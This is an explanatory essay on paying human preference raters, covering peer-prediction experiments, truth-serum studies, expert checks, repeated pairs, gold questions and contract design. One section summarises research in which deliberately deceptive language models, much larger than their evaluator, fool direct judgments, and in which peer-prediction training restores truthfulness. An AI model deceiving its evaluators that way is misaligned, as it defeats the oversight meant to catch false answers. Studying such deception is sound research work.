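Players only had to look at a candy to know what to report, so the experiment did not expose flat pay's greatest weakness for labelling, which is that raters can skip the reading. Gao and colleagues think that truth may have been the easiest thing to report, and that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honest work takes much more effort than the alternatives. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) make a similar objection in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, and add that repeated games are very different from normal online work.

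But effort also makes the shortcut more attractive. Suppose that looking at the candies in Treatment 2 took 20 cents' worth of effort over a game. Honest players would net 78 cents, while a lone player who never looked and always claimed gummy bears would earn 87 cents from honest partners. Honesty would no longer be an equilibrium. A developer would need larger stakes to restore it, which would also raise the reward for coordinating. When reading takes effort, agreement pay has a purpose it lacked in the candy game, which is to get raters to read, but this doesn't show that it would succeed.

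Several other differences do favour agreement pay. The tutorial presented lying as acceptable, because the researchers worried that MTurk workers associate lying with rejection or punishment. It used the neutral phrase "make a claim" and stressed that the clown couldn't check. A labelling guideline asks raters for their judgment, which should make some of them reluctant to misreport. Permission to lie can't explain the whole gap between treatments, since most players on flat pay told the truth, but it may have made players more willing to claim whatever paid more.

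Players also learned from their partners' claims. A developer can hide other raters' labels and compare each rater with a new person on every pair of responses, which would make it harder for raters to settle on a shared habit. For this reason, Gao and colleagues recommend random rematching in future experiments. Shuffling the order of the two responses independently for each rater also helps, because raters then don't gain by all choosing "left", as players gained by all claiming "gummy bears".

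Other features of labelling make it less favourable to agreement pay than the candy game was:

- Players had no way to talk, but MTurk workers constantly exchange information on forums. The researchers had to monitor those forums to keep people from discussing the task.
- A game lasted about five minutes. A rater who judges thousands of pairs and sees her bonus each week has far longer to discover what pays, even if the feedback is less detailed.
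- The researchers chose proportions that made truth an equilibrium. In the running example with longer and shorter responses, plain matching gives an honest rater a reason to misreport even before anyone else does.
- Nobody had an unusual taste in candies that she had to hide, since her task was to report a fact.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many raters would misreport if paid for agreement, but good evidence against assuming that people will choose the truthful equilibrium because it seems natural. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had argued that people would choose it under their original rule, citing limited communication and people's ethical preferences. Players in the candy game could not communicate directly, but most of them still stopped reporting truthfully or never did so.

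### Counting and grading for a bonus

Paying for agreement looks better when the answer takes effort to find. In *Enhancing reliability using peer consistency evaluation in human computation*, Huang and Fu (2013) had workers count the nouns in a list of 30 English words and paid a bonus to those whose count matched that of one randomly chosen worker. Faltings and colleagues report that this bonus raised accuracy more than a bonus for matching a known answer did.

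Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared many incentives for workers classifying a website's content. Faltings and colleagues report that agreement-based schemes worked best, and that Shaw's team thought workers had become more objective by considering what others would answer. This helps when workers are identifying what a website contains, but when they are judging which condolence letter is kinder, it can replace the judgment the developer wants.

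Neither task had an answer that workers could expect to be common before they looked. Faltings and colleagues therefore designed one that did. MTurk workers counted the cameras, phones, camcorders and binoculars visible in a photo of a crowd. The correct number was 34. Some workers first read that images in earlier data contained 60 devices on average, others that they contained 34, and others read neither statement. The researchers combined these hints with different payments:

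- a flat 5 cents
- 1 cent, plus 4 cents for "a reasonable count"
- 1 cent, plus 4 cents for coming within one of another worker's count
- 1 cent, plus a simplified peer truth serum, which added 1 cent for a match near the current average count and 6 cents for a match elsewhere
- a simplified Bayesian truth serum, with wording taken from Shaw's experiment

Another version of the experiment paid a flat 1 cent. The next table shows how far each group's average count was from 34.

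| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | – | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

After the misleading hint, the error was 5.63 with flat pay, 3.34 with plain matching and 0.80 with the peer truth serum. The difference between plain matching and flat pay was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The peer truth serum's improvement was significant over flat pay (p = 0.009) and nearly significant over plain matching (p = 0.06).

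Much of the variation between groups may come from who happened to take the task. Workers paid a flat 1 cent had an error 2.79 lower than those paid a flat 5 cents, a larger reduction than the one seen with matching, yet nobody expects workers to count better for less money. The researchers posted each treatment in two batches, morning and evening, instead of assigning workers at random, to keep them from noticing that others were paid on different terms.

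Workers may also have taken the peer truth serum's prices as advice. Someone told that the average is 60, but that a match near it pays only 1 cent, might conclude that the right answer is a different number. This would correct the bias without workers having to calculate what their peers would answer. However, when the hint was the correct number, taking the prices as advice would have led workers away from the right answer, and the average count was still only 2.17 off.

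In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) tested a version of the peer truth serum that estimates how common each answer is from the reports. Students on an artificial intelligence course graded classmates' solutions to programming quizzes, using the correct solutions as a guide, and earned bonus points towards their own marks. Three groups took turns under flat rewards, plain matching and the peer truth serum. The researchers compared the students' grades with those of teaching assistants.

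The first two quizzes showed no significant difference. Each student had graded only four partial solutions, so the researchers raised the number to ten for the third quiz.

| Reward in the third quiz | Students | Grades that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 14 | 11.98% |
| Plain matching | 16 | 10.48% |
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |

The peer truth serum beat plain matching (p = 0.026) and flat rewards (p = 0.0497), but neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Each reward also went to a different group of students in that quiz, so the best group may have contained better graders. Plain matching and flat rewards did not differ significantly (p = 0.56), but with about 15 students in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

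The camera and grading experiments suggest that paying more for rarer answers may work better than paying for plain matching. Both had an outside standard for accuracy. An improvement on such tasks could carry over to preference labels that depend on factual errors or broken code, but it is much weaker evidence about labels that depend on tone.

### Being told that honesty pays

People can respond to a payment formula or to what researchers tell them about it. According to Gao and colleagues, only one experiment before theirs had set out to evaluate the incentives of a peer prediction rule. That experiment, a 2012 survey, asked 2,155 American psychologists whether they had used any of ten questionable research practices, with incentives based on Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. One group learned that more truthful answers would produce a larger donation to a charity of their choice. The other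 group learned only that the researchers would make a donation.

The share of respondents who admitted stopping data collection early, after finding the desired result, rose from 15.6% to 22.5%. The share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it rose from 27.0% to 35.0%. Only these two increases were statistically significant after correction for ten comparisons. The share who admitted falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, a large proportional increase but statistically uncertain (p = 0.07). Across the other nine practices, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%.

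The increases were generally larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, which fits the idea that the incentive overcame embarrassment. The researchers couldn't check individual answers, so they had to assume that the extra admissions were true. They also didn't explain the scoring to respondents, and only gave them a link to the article describing the formula. Most people who answered more frankly must therefore have been responding to the statement that honesty would help a charity.

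Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used tasks for which they knew what honest answers should look like on average. In one, 3,854 MTurk workers each flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. The researchers also told about half of them that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top third of scores would earn a 50-cent bonus. Honest reports should average 50% tails, but tails made up 43% of reports in the control group and 47% in the bonus group. If people lied only by reporting tails as heads, they misreported 14% of tails in the control group and 6% in the bonus group.

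Prelec's formula probably didn't produce this improvement. It rewards an honest answer because a person's own view is evidence about what others will report, but a fair coin toss isn't evidence about anyone else's tosses. The formula therefore can't distinguish a true report of tails from a false one. If tails turned out more common than participants predicted, everyone would earn more by saying "tails", including those who had flipped heads. Participants didn't know the formula or their scores, so the simplest explanation is that they responded to the announcement. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may have caused the entire improvement.

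In their next experiment, they tried to separate the two effects. About 3,000 people rolled a die five times and earned a cent for each point they reported. A control group received no warning, a second group heard about the algorithm, and a third also saw the current score beside each possible answer. The chi-squared statistic, which is zero when all six numbers are reported equally often, was 387 for the control group, 148 for the second group and 101 for the third. The announcement alone accounted for most of the improvement, and the difference between the second and third groups was not significant. Their five-roll totals did differ, with those of the group that saw scores closer to honest totals.

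In a third experiment, people named their own fee, from 10 cents to $1, for a quiz on state capitals. Fewer people chose $1 when they heard about the algorithm. Displaying the scores shifted the choices again, with a new cluster at 80 cents. Frank and colleagues interpret the cluster as people who were willing to work for that amount but had not shown up before. But people who see a score beside each answer can also pick a high-scoring one regardless of what they think the work is worth, and the experiment has no correct answer that would distinguish the two explanations. Raising the control group's pay to match the others did not improve honesty in any of the three experiments, so the extra money alone doesn't explain the results.

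Announcements were much less effective in the camera experiment. Promising a bonus for a "reasonable" count increased the average error with every hint, and the increase was statistically significant when the hint was correct (p = 0.01). The Bayesian truth serum produced the largest errors in two of the three columns. It also confused workers. The share who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who found the instructions clear fell from 95% to 78%. A simpler message worked in experiments related to Huang and Fu's, where workers did significantly better when researchers merely told them that their answers would become the standard for evaluating others.

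These results are compatible if a promise to reward honesty mainly affects people who already know the answer and have a reason to hide it. The psychologists knew what they had done, and the people rolling dice could see the result. Someone counting cameras has to find the answer first, and a vague promise doesn't help with that. Preference labelling involves both problems. A rater who has read the responses and is tempted to report the majority's choice might respond to a message about honesty, but a rater who hasn't read them has no judgment of her own to report. To show that a payment formula improved the labels, a developer would need a comparison group that hears the same message but earns flat pay.

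### When the participants are language models

These experiments measured what people reported. None of them trained a reward model on those reports, so the effect of agreement pay on a reward model's scores has to be inferred.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses peer prediction to train a model. Several language models answer a question, and each answer's score depends on how much it helps another model, the expert, predict a different participant's answer. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the high-scoring answer in each pair over the low-scoring one. This recovered most of the truthfulness the model had lost in earlier, deliberately malicious training, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. When the participants were deceptive models five to twenty times the size of the evaluator, the evaluator's direct judgments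 were worse than random guessing, but peer prediction still worked with size differences of more than a hundredfold. The result supports using the scoring rule to identify truthful answers. It is not evidence about paid raters, because the training pushed the model directly towards high-scoring answers, whereas a person has to understand the payment, decide whether reading is worth the effort and guess what other people will do.

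## Paying on known answers, expert checks and self-consistency

A developer can pay a rater for matching an expert's labels, her own earlier labels on the same pairs, or the known answers to gold questions, rather than for matching other raters. Other raters' reports then have no effect on her pay, so she gains nothing by coordinating with them. She may still gain by imitating the expert, following a fixed habit or guessing which answers the developer expects.

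Paying raters for how well the finished model performs would be more direct, but it isn't practical, as Liu and colleagues explain in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Developers pool labels from many raters, often add AI-generated data, and judge the model on dozens of measures, so they can't trace a good or bad result to one person.

### What a match with an expert reveals

In the model that Liu and colleagues use, a rater judges a share η of her pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Suppose that a careful rater picks response A with probability p and the expert picks it with probability p_e. A rater who tosses a coin matches the expert half the time. A careful one matches with probability

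p × p_e + (1 − p)(1 − p_e) = (1 + c)/2, where c = (2p − 1)(2p_e − 1)

Combining the two cases gives

P(match) = η(1 + c)/2 + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + cη)/2

The value c is an average over many pairs. It is 1 if careful raters and the expert always make the same choice, close to 0 if most pairs are near ties, and negative if the two usually disagree.

Suppose that on every pair, 72% of careful raters prefer the same response, and the expert's tastes are typical of theirs. Then c is about 0.2. A rater who is careful on all her pairs matches the expert 60% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of them matches 58% of the time. The developer therefore has to detect a difference of two percentage points to tell that a rater is careless on a fifth of her pairs.

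Published agreement rates suggest that real projects do somewhat better. WebGPT's raters agreed with researchers on 74% of comparisons, which implies that cη was 0.48 and that c was at least 0.48. Anthropic's figure of 63% implies that c was at least 0.26. If c is 0.48, raising η from 0.8 to 1 increases agreement from 69% to 74%.

Liu and colleagues studied how many checks a developer needs by calculating a lower bound on the errors of any test for telling a fully careful rater from one who falls short. They applied it to four preference datasets, using the datasets' own preference probabilities or estimates from reward models. For PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, bringing the errors down to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checked items per rater. Skywork needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

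These figures are optimistic because the floor holds even for a checker who knows exactly what share of people prefer each response. In the example with c = 0.2, the floor allows a test with about 190 checks to have an error rate as low as 10% in each direction. A test that only counts matches with an ordinary expert needs about 4,000 checks to do as well. Even a few hundred checks is a lot for a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to pay for that much expert time could have the experts label the data instead, and would then need a way to check the experts.

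A low c also weakens the incentive to read. If a match with the expert pays $1, careful reading raises a rater's expected payment by c/2 per checked pair. When c is 0.2, that is 10 cents, compared with 30 cents in the earlier example of spot checks. If reading a pair takes 9 cents' worth of effort, the developer would have to check over 90% of pairs to make reading worthwhile, or check 9% and pay more than $10 a match.

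For an honest rater who disagrees with the expert, c can be negative. Suppose the expert always prefers the warmer of two condolence letters and Ana always prefers the more restrained one. If she reads carefully and reports honestly, she never matches the expert. Tossing a coin earns her 50 cents per check on average, and choosing the warmer letter earns her $1. A developer that wants raters to apply the expert's standard may accept this, but it can't treat the labels as evidence of what raters themselves prefer.

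### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing each rater with herself instead, by repeating some randomly chosen pairs, as Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest. A rater who tosses coins repeats her answer half the time. A careful rater does so with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the chance that her choice amounts to a guess even though she has read the pair properly. Together these give

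P(same label twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

The formula is the same as the one for expert checks, except that 1 − δ replaces c. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is careful on 80% of her pairs gives the same answer to a repeated pair 86% of the time, and a fully careful rater does so 95% of the time. About 65 repeats are enough for a test that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, compared with 4,000 expert checks. This assumes that a rater is careful both times she sees a pair or neither time. If her lapses are independent, the less careful rater repeats her answer only 79% of the time and is even easier to detect.

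The advantage depends on why raters disagree. Liu and colleagues assume that raters differ from one another but each holds a steady view. If 72% of raters always prefer A and 28% always prefer B, each of them can be perfectly consistent. But the same split could also arise if every rater were undecided and picked A 72% of the time. A careful rater would then repeat her answer only 60% of the time. That makes 1 − δ equal to 0.2, the same as c, so repeated questions would be no more informative than expert checks.

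Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their pay simulations, so careful raters repeat their own answers 99% of the time. That rate seems high for preference data, given how much some people's scores for identical responses varied in the cases Ghafouri and colleagues collected. A developer would need to measure δ on raters it already trusts, using pairs as close as those in the real data.

A more basic problem is that careless raters may not choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response gives the same label every time. If each consistent repeat pays $1, she earns $1 per repeat, while a careful rater with δ = 0.1 earns 95 cents on average and has to read the responses. Raising the payment increases the advantage of choosing by length. The developer would estimate her η at 111%, which might look suspicious, but an honest rater with firm views would produce the same figure.

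When a comparison is repeated to check a rater's consistency, reversing the order of the responses catches raters who always click on the left. It doesn't catch those who choose by length, or who notice the repeats and remember or write down their answers. A long gap before the repeat makes remembering harder, but it also gives honest raters more time to change their minds.

Paying for self-consistency protects dissent. Ana can prefer restrained letters, or the accurate advice about the wine stain, and earn as much as a rater with the opposite view. Honest raters lose money only if they learn something between the two showings or see the responses as nearly tied.

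### Gold questions chosen by a reward model

Gold questions address the habit of choosing longer responses more directly, provided that the shorter response is clearly better in some of them. Earlier evidence on paying for correct answers to gold questions is mixed. A 2011 study by Harris found that bonuses based on gold questions made crowd workers more accurate, but in Huang and Fu's noun-counting task, a bonus for matching another worker improved accuracy more.

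The difficulty with preference data is finding pairs with a definite answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for these questions. The answer must be nearly certain, so that a wrong response indicates carelessness rather than a different taste. The questions must also look like the rest of the work, or raters will concentrate on them and skim everything else.

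They run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those on which it is most confident. Experts can then check the selection. They tested the method with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on six datasets. Among the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for most datasets. This supports the method, although the recorded preferences in one of the six, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 rather than people.

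The team then recruited 90 raters on Prolific and asked each to pick the safer response in nine pairs from a PKU safety dataset. Two of the nine were gold questions, and raters who got both right received a bonus worth half their base payment. The raters knew about the bonus and that the questions that determined it would look like the others.

For 45 raters, the gold questions were two ordinary pairs on which a reward model trained on the dataset gave the favoured response a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Such instructed questions are common in surveys but easy to recognise. The researchers compared the accuracy of raters who earned the bonus with that of raters who didn't on the other seven pairs.

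| Type of gold question | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair, chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying good raters. The two gaps differ in that direction, but by only 4.1 points, less than a third of a question per rater. With seven answers from each of 90 people, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points even if equal numbers passed and failed, so a second trial could easily have given the opposite result.

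The instructions may also have confused careful raters. In one gold question, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media. In the published version, the user's message ends with a sentence telling the rater to select the response with harmful advice. A careful rater could mistake this sentence for part of the user's message, pick the safer response as the task required, and lose the bonus. Such raters would raise the average accuracy of those who failed and narrow the gap in this arm.

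The trial tested whether gold questions can sort raters. It can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both arms offered the same bonus and no group worked for flat pay. The seven other pairs were also clear-cut, since the researchers kept only those on which a reward model gave the preferred response a probability above 0.9. With only two gold questions, someone who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. The researchers recommend a few tens of gold questions, and up to a hundred, partly because raters who compare notes can identify a small set.

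### Agreement with an existing model

If a reward model picks the gold questions and supplies the answers, the bonus goes to raters who agree with that model. This does little harm on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. For example, few people with considered views on safety would favour a response that gives instructions for smuggling weapons, so even raters who disagree with the model on other pairs usually lose nothing by answering honestly.

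A model that supplies the gold answers may be confidently wrong. Suppose careful raters agree with 95% of its answers. If the developer pays a bonus only for a perfect score on 20 gold questions, a careful rater has a 36% chance of earning it, while a rater who copies a chatbot that agrees with the model 99% of the time has an 82% chance. Requiring only 16 correct answers raises the careful rater's chance to 99.7%, but the copier would almost certainly pass too.

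A reward model may also have learned to favour longer responses. If the longer response is correct in 80% of the gold questions, a rater who always chooses it has a 63% chance of answering at least 16 out of 20 correctly. If the developer selects the questions so that the shorter response is correct in half of them, her chance falls to 0.6%.

Choosing gold questions by the model's confidence creates another problem, because raters can often recognise clear pairs. A rater who sees at a glance that only one response is dangerous may suspect a gold question and answer carefully. She may also realise that a close pair is unlikely to be a gold question and answer it without much thought. The gold questions would then measure her effort on easy pairs, although the developer most needs careful labels on hard ones.

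They are also the questions on which a chatbot is most likely to be right. *How Humans Help LLMs* doesn't model this shortcut, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies a closely related case, in which an AI model proposes a label and a person reviews it. It builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who showed that paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion loses money only when the AI is wrong, so the payment needed to keep her checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate.

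Suppose reading a pair takes 9 cents' worth of effort and always reveals the right answer. If the AI is wrong on 10% of pairs, reading is worthwhile only if the bonus for a correct label exceeds 90 cents. The bonus has to exceed $9 at an error rate of 1%, and $900 at an error rate of one in 10,000.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes concentrating the bonus on what it calls sentinel tasks. For preference labels, a developer could use pairs that experts can settle and that popular chatbots get wrong as gold questions. If chatbots were wrong on half of the gold questions and each correct answer earned a $1 bonus, a rater who read the pairs and answered correctly would earn an average of 50 cents more per gold question than one who copied a chatbot's answers. Such questions would be harder to find than those on which a reward model is confident, and the developer would need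 to replace them as chatbots improved.

### A bonus for passing or a payment per check

Once a developer has chosen what to check, it can pay a bonus to raters who reach a cutoff, or pay a small amount for each check they pass. Economists call these binary and linear contracts. The bonus is simpler to explain, but it gives raters little reason to do much better than the cutoff.

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 pairs, and reading each pair takes effort she values at 9 cents. Twenty of the pairs are hidden gold questions, which she gets right 95% of the time if she reads them and half the time if she doesn't. She earns a $100 bonus if she gets at least 16 of the gold questions right.

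| Share of pairs read carefully | Chance of earning the bonus | Expected bonus minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | $9.70 |
| 90% | 96.4% | $15.40 |
| 80% | 86.3% | $14.30 |
| None | 0.6% | $0.60 |

She does best by reading about 86% of the pairs. If she reads everything, she is so likely to pass that she loses almost nothing by skipping a few pairs. As she skips more, her risk of failing grows, until skipping another would lose her more than it saves.

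With linear pay, by contrast, skipping any pairs lowers her expected pay. Each tenth of the pairs she skips lowers her expected score by 4.5 percentage points, however careful she is on the rest. If the developer pays her $200 times her score, she loses $9 for each tenth she skips, which equals the value she places on the effort saved. At any higher rate, she does best by reading every pair.

Liu and colleagues compare the two kinds of contract with an ideal in which the developer can see η directly and pay raters a fixed wage for the right amount of care. Real checks leave pay partly to luck. Raters who dislike risk want compensation for that, so the developer is worse off than in the ideal. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

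- 1/√(n log n) for a threshold bonus
- 1/n for linear pay

Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter with linear pay, but only to about 44% with a threshold. Linear pay improves faster because averaging more checks reduces the role of luck. With a threshold, raters respond to more accurate checks by working closer to the cutoff, so they still have a real chance of failing. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract based on the same checks can improve at a faster rate than linear pay. These rates apply to large numbers of checks and ignore constant factors, so we can't use them to tell which contract is better with 20 checks.

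In earlier work, Frick, Iijima and Ishii favoured threshold bonuses, whose shortfall shrinks exponentially in their model. They assumed that people choose from a fixed list of effort levels and so can't reduce their effort slightly, but a rater with 1,000 pairs to judge can always do so by skipping one more.

The type of check matters as well as the number. Writing c for the coefficient on η in either matching formula, Liu and colleagues measure the information in one check as

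c² / (1 − c²η²)

When η is 0.9, this is 0.041 for an expert check with c = 0.2 and 2.36 for a repeat with δ = 0.1, where the coefficient is 0.9. Under linear pay, one repeat is therefore equivalent to about 57 expert checks. This comparison again assumes that careless raters toss coins, so it doesn't apply to those who choose by length.

In theory, the number of checks doesn't matter to raters who don't mind risk, because they care only about the average payment. For them, the obstacle is the size of the payments. Suppose reading 1,000 pairs takes effort that a rater values at $90. To make that effort worthwhile with expert checks at c = 0.2, the developer has to pay $900 times the match rate, which would average $540 for a careful rater. If the developer wants to spend only $150 on her, she has to start the job owing $390, which few raters would accept. With repeats at δ = 0.1, the developer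 pays $200 times the match rate, and she starts owing $40.

The gold-question paper acknowledges that linear pay improves faster but gives a reason to prefer a threshold. A threshold lets the developer predict roughly how much care raters will take, because they will aim slightly above it. Liu and colleagues find no such guarantee under linear pay. All of these results come from proofs and simulations. The Prolific trial used only a pass-or-fail bonus, so it provides no evidence on how raters respond to linear pay.

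### How the methods compare

The next table sets these three methods beside flat pay and plain peer matching.

| Basis for pay | What earns money | Who is penalised for honest dissent | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | Completing the work | Nobody | Clicking without reading | No checks to fund, but no reward for care |
| Peer matching | The label another rater is likely to give | Raters with minority views | Any cue that raters share, such as length | At least two labels per pair |
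| Expert checks | The label the expert is likely to give | Raters whose views differ from the expert's | Learning the expert's taste | Often hundreds of expert judgments per rater |
| Self-consistency | Giving the same label twice | Nobody with a steady view, but raters who change their minds lose | Any fixed habit, such as choosing by length | Tens of repeated pairs per rater |
| Gold questions | The fixed answer on clear pairs | Raters who dispute a gold answer | Recognising the questions or copying a chatbot | Finding, checking and replacing tens of questions |

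A developer can learn more by combining the checks than by relying on one. A rater who often contradicts the expert could be careless or have unusual taste. If she also gives the same answers to repeated pairs and does well on gold questions, unusual taste is the better explanation, and the developer has a reason to keep her labels. Someone who clicks at random scores about 50% on all three checks. A rater who always chooses by length is perfectly consistent but gets only half of the gold questions right if the set is balanced so that the longer response is correct half the time.

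A rater who copies a good chatbot is much harder to identify. She will usually give the same answer when a question is repeated, pass ordinary gold questions, and agree with the expert as often as the chatbot does. Gold questions that chatbots get wrong can identify her when the answer depends on a fact or a piece of code, but not when she is comparing two condolence letters that differ only in warmth.
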